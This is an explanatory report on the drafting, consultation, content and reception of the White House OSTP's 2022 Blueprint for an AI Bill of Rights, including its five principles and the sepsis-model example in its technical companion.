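# Marc Aidinoff and the drafting of the 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

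## What is the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and what force did it have?

The *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* is a 73-page white paper that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published on 4 October 2022. It sets out five protections that people in the United States should have when an automated system affects them, for instance when software screens a job application or helps a bank decide on a loan. OSTP defines an "automated system" as any system that uses computation to make or aid decisions, determine outcomes or collect data, whether or not anyone calls it AI. Marc Aidinoff, a historian of technology, was acting chief of staff and then chief of staff of OSTP while it prepared the paper. According to *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Announces Senior Staff Additions* (2022), his role included coordinating OSTP's work on "algorithmic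 accountability", but no known source credits him with any particular passage.

OSTP gave the five principles these names:

- Safe and Effective Systems (developers should test a system before release and keep monitoring it)
- Algorithmic Discrimination Protections (a system should not treat groups differently without justification)
- Data Privacy (people should have a say in how others use their data)
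- Notice and Explanation (people should know that a system is in use and how it affects them)
- Human Alternatives, Consideration, and Fallback (people should be able to opt out where appropriate, and to reach a person when something goes wrong)

A longer technical companion follows, giving reasons, expectations and examples for each principle. OSTP wrote it for governments at every level and companies of every size, but none of them had to follow it.

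### What OSTP can and cannot do

Congress established OSTP in 1976 to advise the President and the rest of the Executive Office on science and technology. The office also coordinates science policy among federal agencies and helps the Office of Management and Budget review federal research spending each year. It is small; it had a staff of 150 when Alondra Nelson took charge in February 2022, according to OSTP's *A New Chapter for the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy* (2022).

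OSTP cannot pass a law, issue a regulation or fine a company, and its contact with the bodies that can is restricted. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, spent 15 months as an OSTP adviser and helped write the Blueprint. He told Hendrix (2022), in *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, that OSTP staff could talk to the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection regulator, only with lawyers in the room the whole time.

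A paper from OSTP takes effect only if Congress passes a statute, a regulator issues a rule, the President signs an order, or a company voluntarily adopts it. OSTP acknowledged this in the Blueprint, noting that some of the protections were already law, such as the civil rights statutes and the safety requirements for medical devices, and that others would need new laws or policies.

### From launch to publication

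- 8 October 2021: Eric Lander, director of OSTP and science adviser to President Biden, and Alondra Nelson, his deputy for science and society, announced the project in WIRED. On the same day OSTP opened a request for information, a formal notice inviting written comments, on biometric technologies such as facial recognition.
- 7 February 2022: Lander resigned after Politico revealed that a White House investigation had found that he mistreated staff, as Scientific American's *Two Scientists Will Replace U.S. Science Adviser Eric Lander* recounts.
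- 16 February 2022: Biden gave Nelson the duties of OSTP director and made Francis Collins, a former head of the National Institutes of Health, acting science adviser, the White House's *President Biden Announces OSTP Leadership* (2022) records.
- 4 October 2022: OSTP published the Blueprint.

The change of leadership does not seem to have put the project in doubt. Nelson had co-written the launch article, and in the week of her appointment OSTP listed "a people's Bill of Rights for automated technologies" among its priorities.

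The launch had raised expectations, though. In *Americans Need a Bill of Rights for an AI-Powered World*, Lander and Nelson (2021) recalled that Americans adopted the original Bill of Rights to guard against a powerful new government, and argued that they now needed one to guard against powerful technologies, which "should be required to respect our democratic values". They called a list of rights only a first step and suggested ways to enforce it. The federal government might refuse to buy software that failed to respect the rights, or require its contractors to use technology that did, and Congress and regulators might fill the gaps with new law. Lander and Nelson presented these as possibilities, not commitments. Lander was firmer at a Stanford conference that autumn, where he said the bill of rights would serve as the basis for regulation and legislation, according to TechTarget (2021).

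By the following October, the word "Blueprint" had been added to the title. Within days, the CHRO Association, which represents heads of human resources at large employers, published a notice, *White House Issues "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights"* (2022), that described the new framing as "a step back" from what the White House had first called for.

### The legal disclaimer

OSTP stated in a disclaimer on the second page of the Blueprint that the paper "is non-binding and does not constitute U.S. government policy". The rest of the disclaimer rules out the indirect ways a government paper can acquire legal weight.

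OSTP stated that the Blueprint creates no right, benefit or defence that a court could enforce against the government or anyone else, so a person refused a loan by an algorithm could not sue on the basis of it. The Blueprint also did not direct how courts or agencies should interpret any existing statute. Following all five principles gave a company no legal protection, since OSTP warned that doing so might not meet the requirements of existing law. Nor did the Blueprint determine the position of the United States in any international negotiation.

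The disclaimer also allows parts of government to depart from the principles. OSTP wrote that agencies could carry on with any work that was already lawful, whether in policing, national security, intelligence or another field. For law enforcement, it wrote that notice, the principle that people should know a system is in use, might be inappropriate or need adjusting where it would expose sources and methods. For national security and defence, it pointed to separate safeguards, mainly the AI ethics principles of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, which the Blueprint could inform "where feasible". It added that agencies remain subject to judicial, privacy and civil liberties oversight even where the five principles do not apply.

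Civil liberties campaigners objected to these allowances. ReNika Moore, who directs the Racial Justice Program of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), welcomed the paper as a step towards protecting rights, according to Common Dreams' *AI Bill of Rights* (2022). But she also told the government to enforce the rights in policing and national security. In a statement carried by The Record, she said the harms in those areas are well documented and fall hardest on marginalised groups. Alex Engler, who studied algorithms and policy at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, similarly argued in *The AI Bill of Rights makes uneven progress on algorithmic protections* that most uses of AI in law enforcement had received too little attention.

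Venkatasubramanian did not really dispute this. He told Hendrix that the concerns about police technology were well known and that there was little governance of it. For example, investigators use software to pick out one person's DNA from a mixture, and much of that work happens before a case reaches court, where rules of evidence would apply. The Blueprint conferred no legal protection, so the allowances took none away, but they weakened it as a statement of values in the area where a mistaken output can lead to someone's imprisonment.

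### The dispute over the name

In American usage, a bill of rights is something citizens can enforce in court. Critics immediately said that OSTP had borrowed the name without the substance. Khari Johnson of WIRED complained that the Blueprint, a non-binding paper aimed at the federal government, left out the large technology companies. Johnson called it "toothless against Big Tech", a phrase that Common Dreams repeated on the day of publication. Kate Kaye's report in Protocol, another technology publication, had a headline about the lack of specific recommendations for AI rules.

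WRAL TechWire reported that the US Chamber of Commerce warned the Blueprint "could handcuff America's ability to compete on the global stage" and said that voluntary frameworks should guide AI instead. The Blueprint was already voluntary, so the warning makes sense only as a fear of what Congress or regulators might build on it.

Engler's criticism was narrower, but more telling because he otherwise defended the paper. He told Hendrix that it was "probably a communications error" to promise an AI Bill of Rights and then deliver a large advisory document. He thought the substance was sound. The Trump administration had put a good deal of effort into AI policy, he said, without setting out broadly what algorithms meant for civil liberties, and a statement of principles means something different when it comes from the White House. He also thought some of the disappointment was misplaced, because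 the executive branch had no authority over search engines, online platforms and their recommender systems.

Engler thought the practical effect would come from regulators, whose plans the White House had listed alongside the Blueprint. One plan was for the Department of Housing and Urban Development to propose rules on automated property appraisal. But regulators' powers had gaps. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces laws against workplace discrimination, could act against an employer that used hiring software from a firm such as HireVue, but not against HireVue itself. As a partial workaround, Venkatasubramanian pointed out that an office in the Department of Labor can set hiring guidelines for any company that holds federal contracts.

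He told Hendrix that critics were "absolutely correct" that the Blueprint had no force of law, and that it was reasonable to find it insufficient. But OSTP does not make laws or regulations, he said, and it had never meant the Blueprint to be either. It was a start, setting out values and practical steps that agencies, state legislatures and campaigners could take up piece by piece. If OSTP had held out for a comprehensive statute like the European Union's AI Act, he said, the Blueprint might never have appeared. He acknowledged that the team "may have had one or two discussions" about the title.

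This is a fair defence of OSTP, which did roughly what an advisory office can do, but a weaker defence of the White House. Two of the measures that Lander and Nelson had floated in 2021, on federal purchasing and federal contractors, were largely within the President's power and did not need a new statute, yet the Blueprint ordered neither. The defence also does not answer Engler's point about the name, because OSTP knew the limits of its own powers when it chose the words "bill of rights".

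### What became of it

Binding instructions came a year later, when Biden signed an executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI on 30 October 2023. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, by the campaign group EPIC (the Electronic Privacy Information Center), the order obliged developers of the most powerful systems to share safety test results with the government and called for guidance on how agencies themselves use AI. *Unpacking OSTP's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2024), from ATARC, a non-profit forum on government technology, treats the order as an extension of the Blueprint's recommendations, with discrimination and privacy among the shared concerns. An executive order binds federal agencies, but a president can revoke it, and Donald Trump revoked this one on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The Blueprint had never been binding, so he did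 not need to revoke it. It is now in the archive of the Biden White House website, marked as historical material.

Lage, Pruitt and Arnold (2024), in *Who Followed the Blueprint?*, searched the public records of 15 federal departments for signs of the Blueprint's influence in its first year. Five departments had mentioned it by name: Commerce, Labor, State, Treasury and Veterans Affairs. Twelve had done work that fitted at least one of its principles, but much of that work grew out of efforts that predated the Blueprint. Health and Human Services had published an AI strategy in January 2021, and the Defense Innovation Board had proposed ethical principles for military AI in 2019. Other steps had a more obvious cause. Treasury, for example, appointed a Responsible AI Official to comply with an executive order of December 2020. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022, eight weeks after the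 Blueprint, made its influence even harder to isolate because AI itself became a public worry.

Lage and colleagues judged the effect on departments "limited to non-existent" but acknowledged that their method could have missed some of it. They read public documents and interviewed no officials, and departments have no reason to record that they took an advisory office's advice. Venkatasubramanian also said that OSTP had tried out its ideas on agencies throughout the drafting, so some influence may have come before publication. In a search for changes after October 2022, that influence would look like an older precedent. The study gives good reason to doubt a large effect but cannot rule out a modest one.

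Federal policy has since moved away from Venkatasubramanian's hope that states would write the principles into their own rules. On 20 March 2026 the White House released a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence. McGuireWoods' *White House Releases AI Legislative Recommendations* explains that the framework urges Congress to set a single federal standard to reduce the friction caused by competing state rules. EPIC's *White House AI Framework Protects AI Companies, Not People* points out that the framework changes no federal or state law on its own, a weakness the Blueprint also had.

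A bill in the Philippines reuses much of the Blueprint's wording. Three members of the House of Representatives filed House Bill 13 in June 2025, and its text, in Policy Observatory's *HB-00013* (2025), includes a chapter headed "AI Bill of Rights" with five rights in the same order as OSTP's five principles. Long stretches are nearly word for word. The bill changes OSTP's "should" to "shall" in the requirement that systems undergo testing before deployment. It mostly replaces "automated systems" with "AI systems", but the original term remains once in the passage on human fallback. It also omits pregnancy and childbirth from OSTP's list of grounds for discrimination but keeps the next words, "related medical conditions", which no longer refer to anything. The bill's explanatory note credits two Filipino legislators with an earlier version and does not mention the United States.

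House Bills 2827 and 3195, which drew comment in August 2026, very probably descend from the same text as House Bill 13. Ferrer and Tupaz's newspaper column *From principles to practice* (2026), which shares its title with the Blueprint's technical companion, lists the five rights in both bills, and they match those in House Bill 13 one for one. House Bill 2827 also has the same short title as House Bill 13, the "Artificial Intelligence Development and Regulation Act" (Manila Bulletin, *AI bill of rights needed to protect Pinoy netizens*, 2026). The link between these two bills and OSTP is inferred from matching headings and titles, whereas the wording of House Bill 13 establishes that it drew on OSTP's text.

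Ferrer and Tupaz think the Blueprint failed to catch on in the United States because rights alone do not settle who enforces them, and they fear the Philippine bills will fail the same way. House Bill 13 does propose an enforcer, an Artificial Intelligence Board that could investigate, issue subpoenas and impose fines. None of this is law yet. At the end of October 2026, a working group was still merging seven House bills on AI into one substitute, according to the Chinese-language news site anoni.net in *菲律賓公民社會的 AI 風險盤點* (2026).

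## How did OSTP collect views from the public, companies and campaigners?

OSTP's consultation began with the WIRED article of 8 October 2021. In it, Lander and Nelson wrote that it would take discussion to settle which rights Americans should have, but they suggested four:

- a right to know when and how AI influences a decision that affects a person's civil rights and civil liberties
- freedom from AI that nobody has carefully audited for accuracy, bias and representative training data
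- freedom from pervasive or discriminatory surveillance at home, at work and in the community
- a right to meaningful recourse when an algorithm does harm

They gave an email address for comments and said they wanted to hear from experts and from ordinary users, such as travellers who had to scan their faces before boarding a plane and teachers whose software was supposed to show which students were not paying attention. OSTP later listed the address among its sources of public input but did not say how many emails it received.

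Over the following year OSTP also issued a formal request for information (RFI) and held two listening sessions, six panel discussions and several private meetings. The RFI and the listening sessions covered only biometric technologies, which identify people or infer things about them from physical signs such as the face or voice. OSTP relied on the panels, the meetings and the emails for views on automated systems in general.

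### The consultation on biometrics

Lander and Nelson said they were starting with biometrics because the technologies were spreading widely and changing fast, and because some were now said to detect emotions and intentions. In its *Notice of Request for Information (RFI) on Public and Private Sector Uses* (2021), OSTP asked about six topics: how organisations use biometric information, how they validate it scientifically, how secure it is, what harm it does, what good it does, and how they govern it. Anyone could reply until 15 January 2022, by email only and in no more than ten pages. Venkatasubramanian, the OSTP adviser, was the contact for questions.

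OSTP received 130 responses, totalling more than 1,000 pages, and asked the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a federally funded research centre, to summarise them. *Synopsis of Responses to OSTP's Request for Information* (Olszewski, Van Pay et al., 2022) lists 47 responses from industry, 38 from non-profit groups, 26 from academia, 12 from people with no affiliation, six from government bodies and one from a labour union, the Teamsters. Respondents included Microsoft, the ACLU, the attorneys general of nine states and the District of Columbia, and Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition to police forces.

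The two listening sessions took place online on 18 and 29 November 2021, and speakers had two minutes each. OSTP put the combined attendance at "upwards of 300", but Olszewski and colleagues, whose institute ran the sessions for OSTP, counted 225 people. The higher figure may count people who attended both sessions twice, though neither OSTP nor Olszewski and colleagues explain the gap. Only 53 people spoke. The largest group was the 71 people from industry, ten of whom spoke. Of the 54 people from civil society and advocacy groups, 28 spoke. Four speakers described themselves as private citizens, so OSTP mostly heard the views of organisations, even though the sessions were for the general public.

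Some respondents objected to the scope of the RFI. OSTP had defined biometric information as any measurement of a person's physical or behavioural characteristics, from DNA to gait, and had asked about inferring mental and emotional states as well as recognising people. Venkatasubramanian told Hendrix that OSTP "got a lot of pushback" from people who already had a definition of biometrics and thought OSTP should not depart from it. He replied that people fight over such definitions because they have a stake in what the definitions cover, and that the government should ask whom a technology affects and harms.

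Respondents disagreed about policy as well as terminology. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, complained in *Information on Public and Private Sector Uses of Biometric Technologies* (2022) that many policy proposals "mistakenly conflate biometrics with other technologies". The Future of Privacy Forum's *When is a Biometric No Longer a Biometric?* reported that most respondents agreed on the core concepts for systems that identify people or verify their identity. They were clearly divided on how far the law should cover systems that detect or classify physical features, such as software that looks for skin cancer.

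Venkatasubramanian's answer is a good reason to ask a broad question in a consultation. A narrow definition would have excluded emotion-reading software, which many respondents criticised. The answer is less helpful for writing a law, because the maker of a skin cancer detector needs to know whether the law applies to it.

### Where respondents agreed and disagreed

Olszewski and colleagues found considerable agreement in the responses. Respondents from all sectors, including companies that sell biometric systems, said that people should give informed consent before anyone collects, uses or shares their biometric data. Respondents also widely accepted that developers must validate their systems by testing the people and procedures around an algorithm as well as the algorithm itself. Those who discussed inferring emotion or character from faces, gait or typing consistently reported that it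 lacked a reliable scientific basis, though some respondents promoted software that analyzes students' faces to measure their engagement in class.

Respondents drew opposite conclusions about the accuracy of facial recognition from the same tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Many pointed out that the best algorithms were up to 99.97 per cent accurate, with negligible differences between demographic groups. Others said that quality varied widely and that the worst algorithms did much worse on Black, Asian and Native American faces, and on women, children and the elderly. Both claims can be true. Accuracy in practice depends on which algorithm a police force or school buys and how well it works in poor light or at an awkward angle, which laboratory tests may not reveal.

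Respondents disagreed most sharply over regulation. Some wanted to ban biometric mass surveillance, emotion detection or all police use of biometrics, and one recommendation was to remove biometric scanners from airport security. Others argued that bans would stifle innovation and hinder sensible rules. Some organisations described safeguards they had adopted voluntarily, while others asked the government not to impose any regulation, oversight or outside audits on them. Many respondents doubted that companies could regulate themselves, and some doubted that government regulation would work much better, citing cases where law enforcement had got around existing protections.

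The synopsis reports respondents' opinions and is not evidence about the technology, because Olszewski and colleagues did not check any of the claims. To avoid appearing to favour anyone, they did not identify who had said what, and they usually attributed a position to "many" or "some" respondents without giving a count.

In its launch announcement, OSTP wrote that it had heard from "hundreds of people" and that nearly all of them were eager for "clear federal leadership and guidelines". The biometrics responses described in the synopsis only partly match this account. Many respondents on both sides of the argument over regulation asked for clear technical standards and guidelines, but they disagreed about whether the government should make anything compulsory.

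### The panels and the private meetings

OSTP held the six panels online over nine days in November 2021, each with a different partner. It set out the programme in *OSTP Announces Public Events in November to Engage the American Public*:

| Date | Theme | Co-host |
|---|---|---|
| 15 November | Consumer rights and protections | German Marshall Fund |
| 16 November | The criminal justice system | Electronic Privacy Information Center |
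| 17 November | Equal opportunities and civil justice | Joint Center for Political and Economic Studies |
| 18 November | AI and democratic values | Mozilla Foundation |
| 18 November | Social welfare and development | New America |
| 23 November | The healthcare system | Center for American Progress |

The co-hosts were all think tanks, campaign groups or foundations, and a federal official moderated each panel. Most of the 32 panellists were academics or advocates, but a few came from industry. Blake Hall, chief executive of the identity verification company ID.me, spoke on social welfare, and Frida Polli, chief executive of the recruitment software company pymetrics, spoke on equal opportunities.

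The private meetings gave companies much more access. OSTP's account of the consultation lists meetings with Meta, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind, along with trade bodies such as the US Chamber of Commerce. It also lists the ACLU and other civil rights groups, and worker organisations such as United for Respect and the Warehouse Worker Resource Center. Another group on the list is Encode Justice, a youth group that campaigns on AI, which is probably the "amazing group of high school kids" whom Venkatasubramanian mentioned to Hendrix. The Teamsters and Clearview AI, which both answered the RFI, are not on the list.

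These meetings are the hardest part of the consultation to assess. OSTP said some were about the Blueprint and others provided general background, but it did not specify which were which or publish what anyone said. The list therefore does not show whether a company or campaign group changed OSTP's mind.

### From the panels to the final text

Requests made at the panels are easier to trace into the Blueprint. According to OSTP's summary of the panel on equal opportunities, panellists wanted people to be able to opt out of automated systems and "receive a fallback to a human process". They also asked for better notice and for explanations of how the systems work and reach decisions. The next day, panellists on social welfare made much the same requests about systems that handle public benefits.

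In the Blueprint's fourth principle, OSTP wrote that people should know when an automated system is in use and understand how and why it contributes to outcomes that affect them. In the fifth, it wrote that they should be able to choose a human alternative "where appropriate" and reach a person if the system fails or they want to appeal. Respondents to the RFI similarly recommended plain-language notice and said that no system should make decisions about a person's freedom or welfare without human oversight.

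OSTP did not adopt every request in full. Some panellists on social welfare wanted automated decisions only where the outcome was positive, so software could grant benefits but never remove them. OSTP instead asked for human consideration of "adverse or high-risk decisions" in sensitive areas, which allows software to recommend cutting off a claimant. The words "where appropriate" also weaken the right to opt out. In a May 2022 letter collected in *Support the OSTP AI Bill of Rights* (2022), the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy group, had urged OSTP to avoid such qualifiers. Nelson left the qualifier out when she presented the fifth principle in *Remarks of Dr. Alondra Nelson at the White House Gathering on Technology* (2022).

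The panels closely match the principles, but this is weak evidence that the panels caused the principles. OSTP wrote the panel summaries itself. Its account of the consultation cites a web page that OSTP consulted on 19 April 2022, so it finished the account no earlier than that. According to CAIDP, Nelson said that same month that the bill of rights would come out in May. If so, OSTP probably had a nearly complete text when it finalised the summaries, and words that the summaries share with the principles, such as "fallback" and "notice", may be OSTP's own.

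OSTP's summaries left out two arguments reported in *Algorithmic Safeguards For the People and By the People*, an independent account that The Regulatory Review published in January 2022. Polli defended algorithmic hiring tools as potentially fairer than the standardised tests that employers have used for decades. Sean Malinowski, a former chief of detectives in Los Angeles, argued that automated systems could reduce police bias by limiting officers' discretion.

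Other panellists questioned the idea of a bill of rights about technology. Jumana Musa of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers said that rules for technology would never address the underlying problems of criminal justice, and that decriminalising addiction, mental illness and poverty would do more for racial justice. OSTP included only a weak version of this view, writing that technology "may or may not be part of" keeping communities safe. Recordings of all six panels went online, so people could check OSTP's summaries against them.

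Much of the content also predated the panels. Lander and Nelson had proposed a right to know about AI decisions and a right to recourse before any panel met. At the launch, Nelson described harms that OSTP had "learned" about, but several were already in her article with Lander, including hiring software that rejected qualified women, wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors, and an algorithm that kept patients from getting transplants.

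In its letter, CAIDP cited the Universal Guidelines for AI, an earlier statement endorsed by more than 300 experts. The guidelines included transparency and "human determination", meaning that a person makes the final decision. OSTP acknowledged related earlier principles, including the OECD's 2019 recommendation on AI and a set of fair information practices that dates back to a 1973 government report.

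The opt-out is the provision most likely to have come from the panels, because Lander and Nelson had proposed recourse after an algorithm did harm but not a right to refuse the algorithm. On notice and explanation, the panels more likely confirmed what OSTP already intended to write. The evidence therefore does not fully support OSTP's claim that the public "played a central role in shaping" the Blueprint.

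### Did the public see a draft?

OSTP does not appear to have opened any draft of the principles for public comment. Its list of engagements does not include a comment period on a draft, and no known source mentions one.

In January 2023, two Republican House committee chairmen, Frank Lucas and James Comer, wrote to OSTP and compared its process with NIST's work on the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide finished that month. FedScoop's *GOP House committee leaders probe ‘conflicting definitions’ in NIST AI framework* reported that they praised NIST for its "workshops, open RFIs, and multiple public drafts" and said OSTP had failed to follow that kind of process. The chairmen asked 17 questions and wanted OSTP to disclose whom it had worked with, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Seek Answers on OSTP's AI Bill of Rights*. Nelson's reply, at the launch of the NIST framework, was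 about coordination within government, not public comment. She said that NIST had been "at the table" while OSTP developed the Blueprint.

In its *Letter to Director Prabhakar* (2022), sent to OSTP's new director 13 days after the Blueprint was published, the Chamber of Commerce complained that the process "was not stakeholder driven" and that the only request for information had been about biometrics rather than AI. The second point is correct, but the first is harder to accept from the Chamber, since OSTP lists meetings with both the Chamber and its AI working group, and the Chamber's technology centre answered the request for information. However, there is no sign that the Chamber was given a draft to comment on. In February 2023 it filed public-records requests to find out who had helped write the Blueprint and which businesses they had consulted, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Business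 Lobby Targets White House AI Ethics Proposal* (2023).

Supporters were in much the same position. CAIDP backed the project from the start, but it complained in a letter that there had been "no word from OSTP about next steps" for almost a year. It was still circulating the letter when the Blueprint came out.

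## How were the five principles and the technical companion written, and what do they ask for?

A team at OSTP worked on the Blueprint for more than a year. Most of what the public knows about the drafting comes from two computer scientists on the project, who were both defending their own work. Venkatasubramanian spoke to Hendrix a week after publication. Sorelle Friedler, OSTP's assistant director for data and democracy, spoke two months later at a public event; the transcript is Brookings' *Unpacking the White House Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022).

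### Working with the agencies

Venkatasubramanian joined OSTP in May 2021, five months before the launch article, and left in August 2022, two months before publication. He told Hendrix that "a whole team" had worked on the project and wanted to pair broad principles with specific steps for carrying them out.

Agencies were in constant contact with OSTP during the drafting. Venkatasubramanian compared the process to "dogfooding", Google's term for trying a product on yourself. The team would take an idea to an agency and see whether it made sense with what the agency was already doing. He described these as initial checks, which could not show that the advice would work in every sector.

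On 18 May 2022 CAIDP wrote to Nelson that she had recently promised the final document within "the next few weeks", but it did not come out until October. Venkatasubramanian did not mention a missed date to Hendrix, but he explained why the work was slow. Everyone in the government had to be comfortable with the text, and specific advice required detailed knowledge of each agency. In hiring, for example, the Department of Labor and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission are responsible for different parts of the process and pass cases to each other. The team also met some early resistance from people inside government who asked why the team was being so negative about technology. He answered that seat belts do not make cars worse and let people drive faster safely.

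These reasons better explain why the project took a year than why it was delayed from May to October. No known source records which agencies objected to the text or what they changed. Harlan Yu, who runs Upturn, a group that works on technology and justice, told the Brookings audience that the allowances for law enforcement and national security were probably a political concession needed to get the paper out at all. Yu was not involved in the drafting, but his guess fits a process in which the whole government had to be comfortable with the text.

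### Which systems the principles cover

The drafters' main choice was to leave AI undefined. Instead, OSTP applied the principles to systems that (1) are automated and (2) could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities, or access to critical resources or services. The first condition excludes little beyond "passive computing infrastructure", such as web hosting and data storage, which plays no part in decisions. The second excludes more. Rights include voting, free speech and privacy; opportunities include education, housing, credit and work; and critical services include healthcare and government benefits. The principles therefore cover a simple formula that ranks prospective tenants but not an advanced chess program.

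OSTP said it made this choice because definitions of AI change as the technology does and because less sophisticated tools can do the same harm. Venkatasubramanian gave Hendrix a third reason, that people apply the label when it suits them. He said logistic regression, a long-established statistical method, "could be AI if you want to sell" and something else if you would rather not talk about it. Engler agreed that a definition would leave out important systems, because many of the models behind mortgage approvals and property appraisals are much simpler than what people usually think of as AI.

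Venkatasubramanian acknowledged that the test "causes a lot of confusion" for people who want lists of good and bad technologies. He did not want to write such lists, because whether a technology does harm depends on where and how people use it.

OSTP did not define "meaningfully", so the test, like OSTP's broad definition of biometrics, leaves companies unsure whether it covers them. OSTP did list examples, from tenant screening to ankle monitors and electrical grid controls, and said safeguards should be proportionate to the harm or risk of harm. A borderline system might therefore meet the test but need few safeguards.

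OSTP counted harm to communities as well as to individuals. Friedler explained at Brookings that software can infer things about people who are not in its data, based on what their friends post or where they live. Such harm may be easier to detect across a neighbourhood than in one person's case.

### The debt to a 1973 report

Friedler said she was "in no way claiming that we are breaking new ground" with the principles. OSTP acknowledged that they were related to the Fair Information Practice Principles, a set of rules for handling personal information. Those rules derive from *Records, Computers, and the Rights of Citizens*, a 1973 report by an advisory committee to the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare. OSTP adopted the elements of the rules most relevant to automated systems and did not confine them to privacy.

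The connection is clearest in the Blueprint's treatment of personal data. The Privacy Act of 1974 lets people see and correct many of the records that federal agencies hold about them, and sue an agency that breaks the rules. OSTP proposed that people should have similar rights to see and correct their data when an automated system uses it, whoever runs the system. At the Brookings event, an audience member recalled that the 1973 report had led almost immediately to the Privacy Act and urged Congress to legislate on the Blueprint in the same way.

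### The five principles

Under Safe and Effective Systems, OSTP wrote that people should be protected from systems that are dangerous or do not work. Developers should consult communities and experts, test a system before release, reduce the risks they find, keep monitoring the system afterwards, and be willing to cancel or withdraw it. They are also responsible for misuse they could have foreseen. OSTP gave the example of stalkers who followed people using a device made for finding lost property. Independent evaluators should confirm that the system is safe and effective, and the results should be public "whenever possible".

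OSTP qualified its call for public reporting with "whenever possible" in all five principles. It explained in the companion that intellectual property, law enforcement or national security might prevent publication, in which case the information should go to oversight bodies and to officials responsible for privacy, civil liberties or ethics. The intellectual property exception could be wide for commercial software, since a vendor may regard much of what a critic wants to know as a trade secret.

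The principle of Algorithmic Discrimination Protections is that people should not face discrimination by algorithms. Developers and users should assess a system's effects on different groups, use representative data and make the system accessible to people with disabilities. They should also look for proxies, meaning data that correlate closely with race or another protected trait, and remove them or at least limit their weight. An independent evaluator should check the results.

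The main limit on this principle is that OSTP's definition of algorithmic discrimination covers only "unjustified" differences between groups. OSTP still expected the organisation to document each disparity and justify any continued use of the system. One of its examples was a healthcare algorithm that predicted patients' needs from the past cost of their care. The algorithm discriminated against Black patients because they generally had less access to care, so less had been spent on them than on equally ill white patients.

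Under the Data Privacy principle, people should be protected from abusive data practices and have a say in how others use their data. Organisations should collect only the data they strictly need for a particular purpose. They should ask permission in plain language and respect people's decisions about access, transfer and deletion, though only "in appropriate ways and to the greatest extent possible". Where they cannot do so, they should build in other safeguards. For data about health, work, education, criminal justice and finance, OSTP also called for ethical review and a ban on some uses.

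OSTP was firmer about surveillance. It said in the companion, without qualification, that continuous monitoring should not be used in workplaces, public educational institutions or public accommodations. Read literally, this would rule out many existing systems. These probably include the delivery van cameras OSTP described elsewhere, which penalised drivers when other cars cut them off.

Under the Notice and Explanation principle, people have a right to know about a system and understand its effects, even when it is only one factor in a decision. The organisation using the system should publish a plain-language description of it, name who is responsible and announce significant changes. OSTP gave the example of a disabled person who lost home care paid for by Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The person's lawyer could not find out why until a witness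 revealed in court that the state had adopted a new algorithm.

This principle doesn't include the qualifier "where appropriate", although the legal disclaimer allows exceptions for law enforcement. The amount of explanation depends on the risk. For high-stakes settings such as criminal justice, OSTP wanted only models whose full behaviour people can explain in advance, which would exclude many machine learning systems.

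Under Human Alternatives, Consideration, and Fallback, whether an opt-out is "appropriate" depends on what people can reasonably expect in the context, with a focus on broad accessibility and on preventing especially harmful effects. OSTP did not attach this condition to the right to reach a person when a system fails or when someone wants to contest a decision. It asks organisations to provide that help promptly, train their staff and make sure a reviewer's decision takes effect throughout the system.

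Even so, a human reviewer may be reluctant to overrule a machine. In one of OSTP's examples, hospital software confused a woman's medication history with her dog's, and doctors were afraid to override it, so she went without pain relief. Jerome Greco, who supervises digital forensics lawyers at the Legal Aid Society in New York, said at Brookings that an official who follows the software's advice has an excuse if things go badly, but one who ignores it takes the blame. OSTP called for training against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Training alone would not remove the incentive Greco described, and he wanted reviewers to be able to overrule a system without suffering for it.

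### How the companion works

Friedler told the Brookings audience that businesses, engineers and policymakers had all asked for help in creating protections, and that OSTP wrote the technical companion in response. It deals with each principle in three parts:

- why the principle is important, with examples of harm
- what people should expect of automated systems, as practical steps
- how the principle can move into practice, with examples of existing laws, policies and technical methods

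Friedler described the expectations as "a sort of checklist" for policymakers and technologists. Many came from ordinary software engineering and product safety. Companies already tested and monitored their products, she said, but OSTP wanted more of them to check for disparities between groups and to give people a way to get help when a system goes wrong.

OSTP meant the examples in the third part to show that its expectations were realistic, and some do so better than others. It cited a 2019 Idaho law that requires pretrial risk assessments, which inform bail decisions, to be shown free of bias before they are used. It also cited laws in at least 24 states that let voters correct a ballot after software wrongly rejects their signature. Both examples are close to what OSTP was proposing. Its example of "navigators", who help people fill in online health insurance forms, is much weaker evidence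 that a company can make an algorithm safe.

### The sepsis model

OSTP's first example of an unsafe or ineffective system was a model that hundreds of hospitals had installed to predict sepsis, a severe response to infection that can damage organs. OSTP wrote that the model did worse than its designer claimed and caused "alert fatigue", in which staff become less responsive to warnings because so many are false. OSTP did not name the model or its maker, but endnote 6 cites Wong, Otles and colleagues' *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), which tested the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the medical records software company Epic Systems.

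The researchers looked back at 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan's health system between December 2018 and October 2019. The model had given each patient a new risk score every 15 minutes. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7 per cent. The researchers measured accuracy by the "area under the curve", the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above one without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The model scored 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

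With the alert set at a score of 6 or higher, the model raised an alert in 18 per cent of all stays but missed 67 per cent of sepsis cases. Only 12 per cent of the patients it flagged went on to have sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one case. The model also added little to what doctors already knew. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, it flagged only 183 who had not received antibiotics in time.

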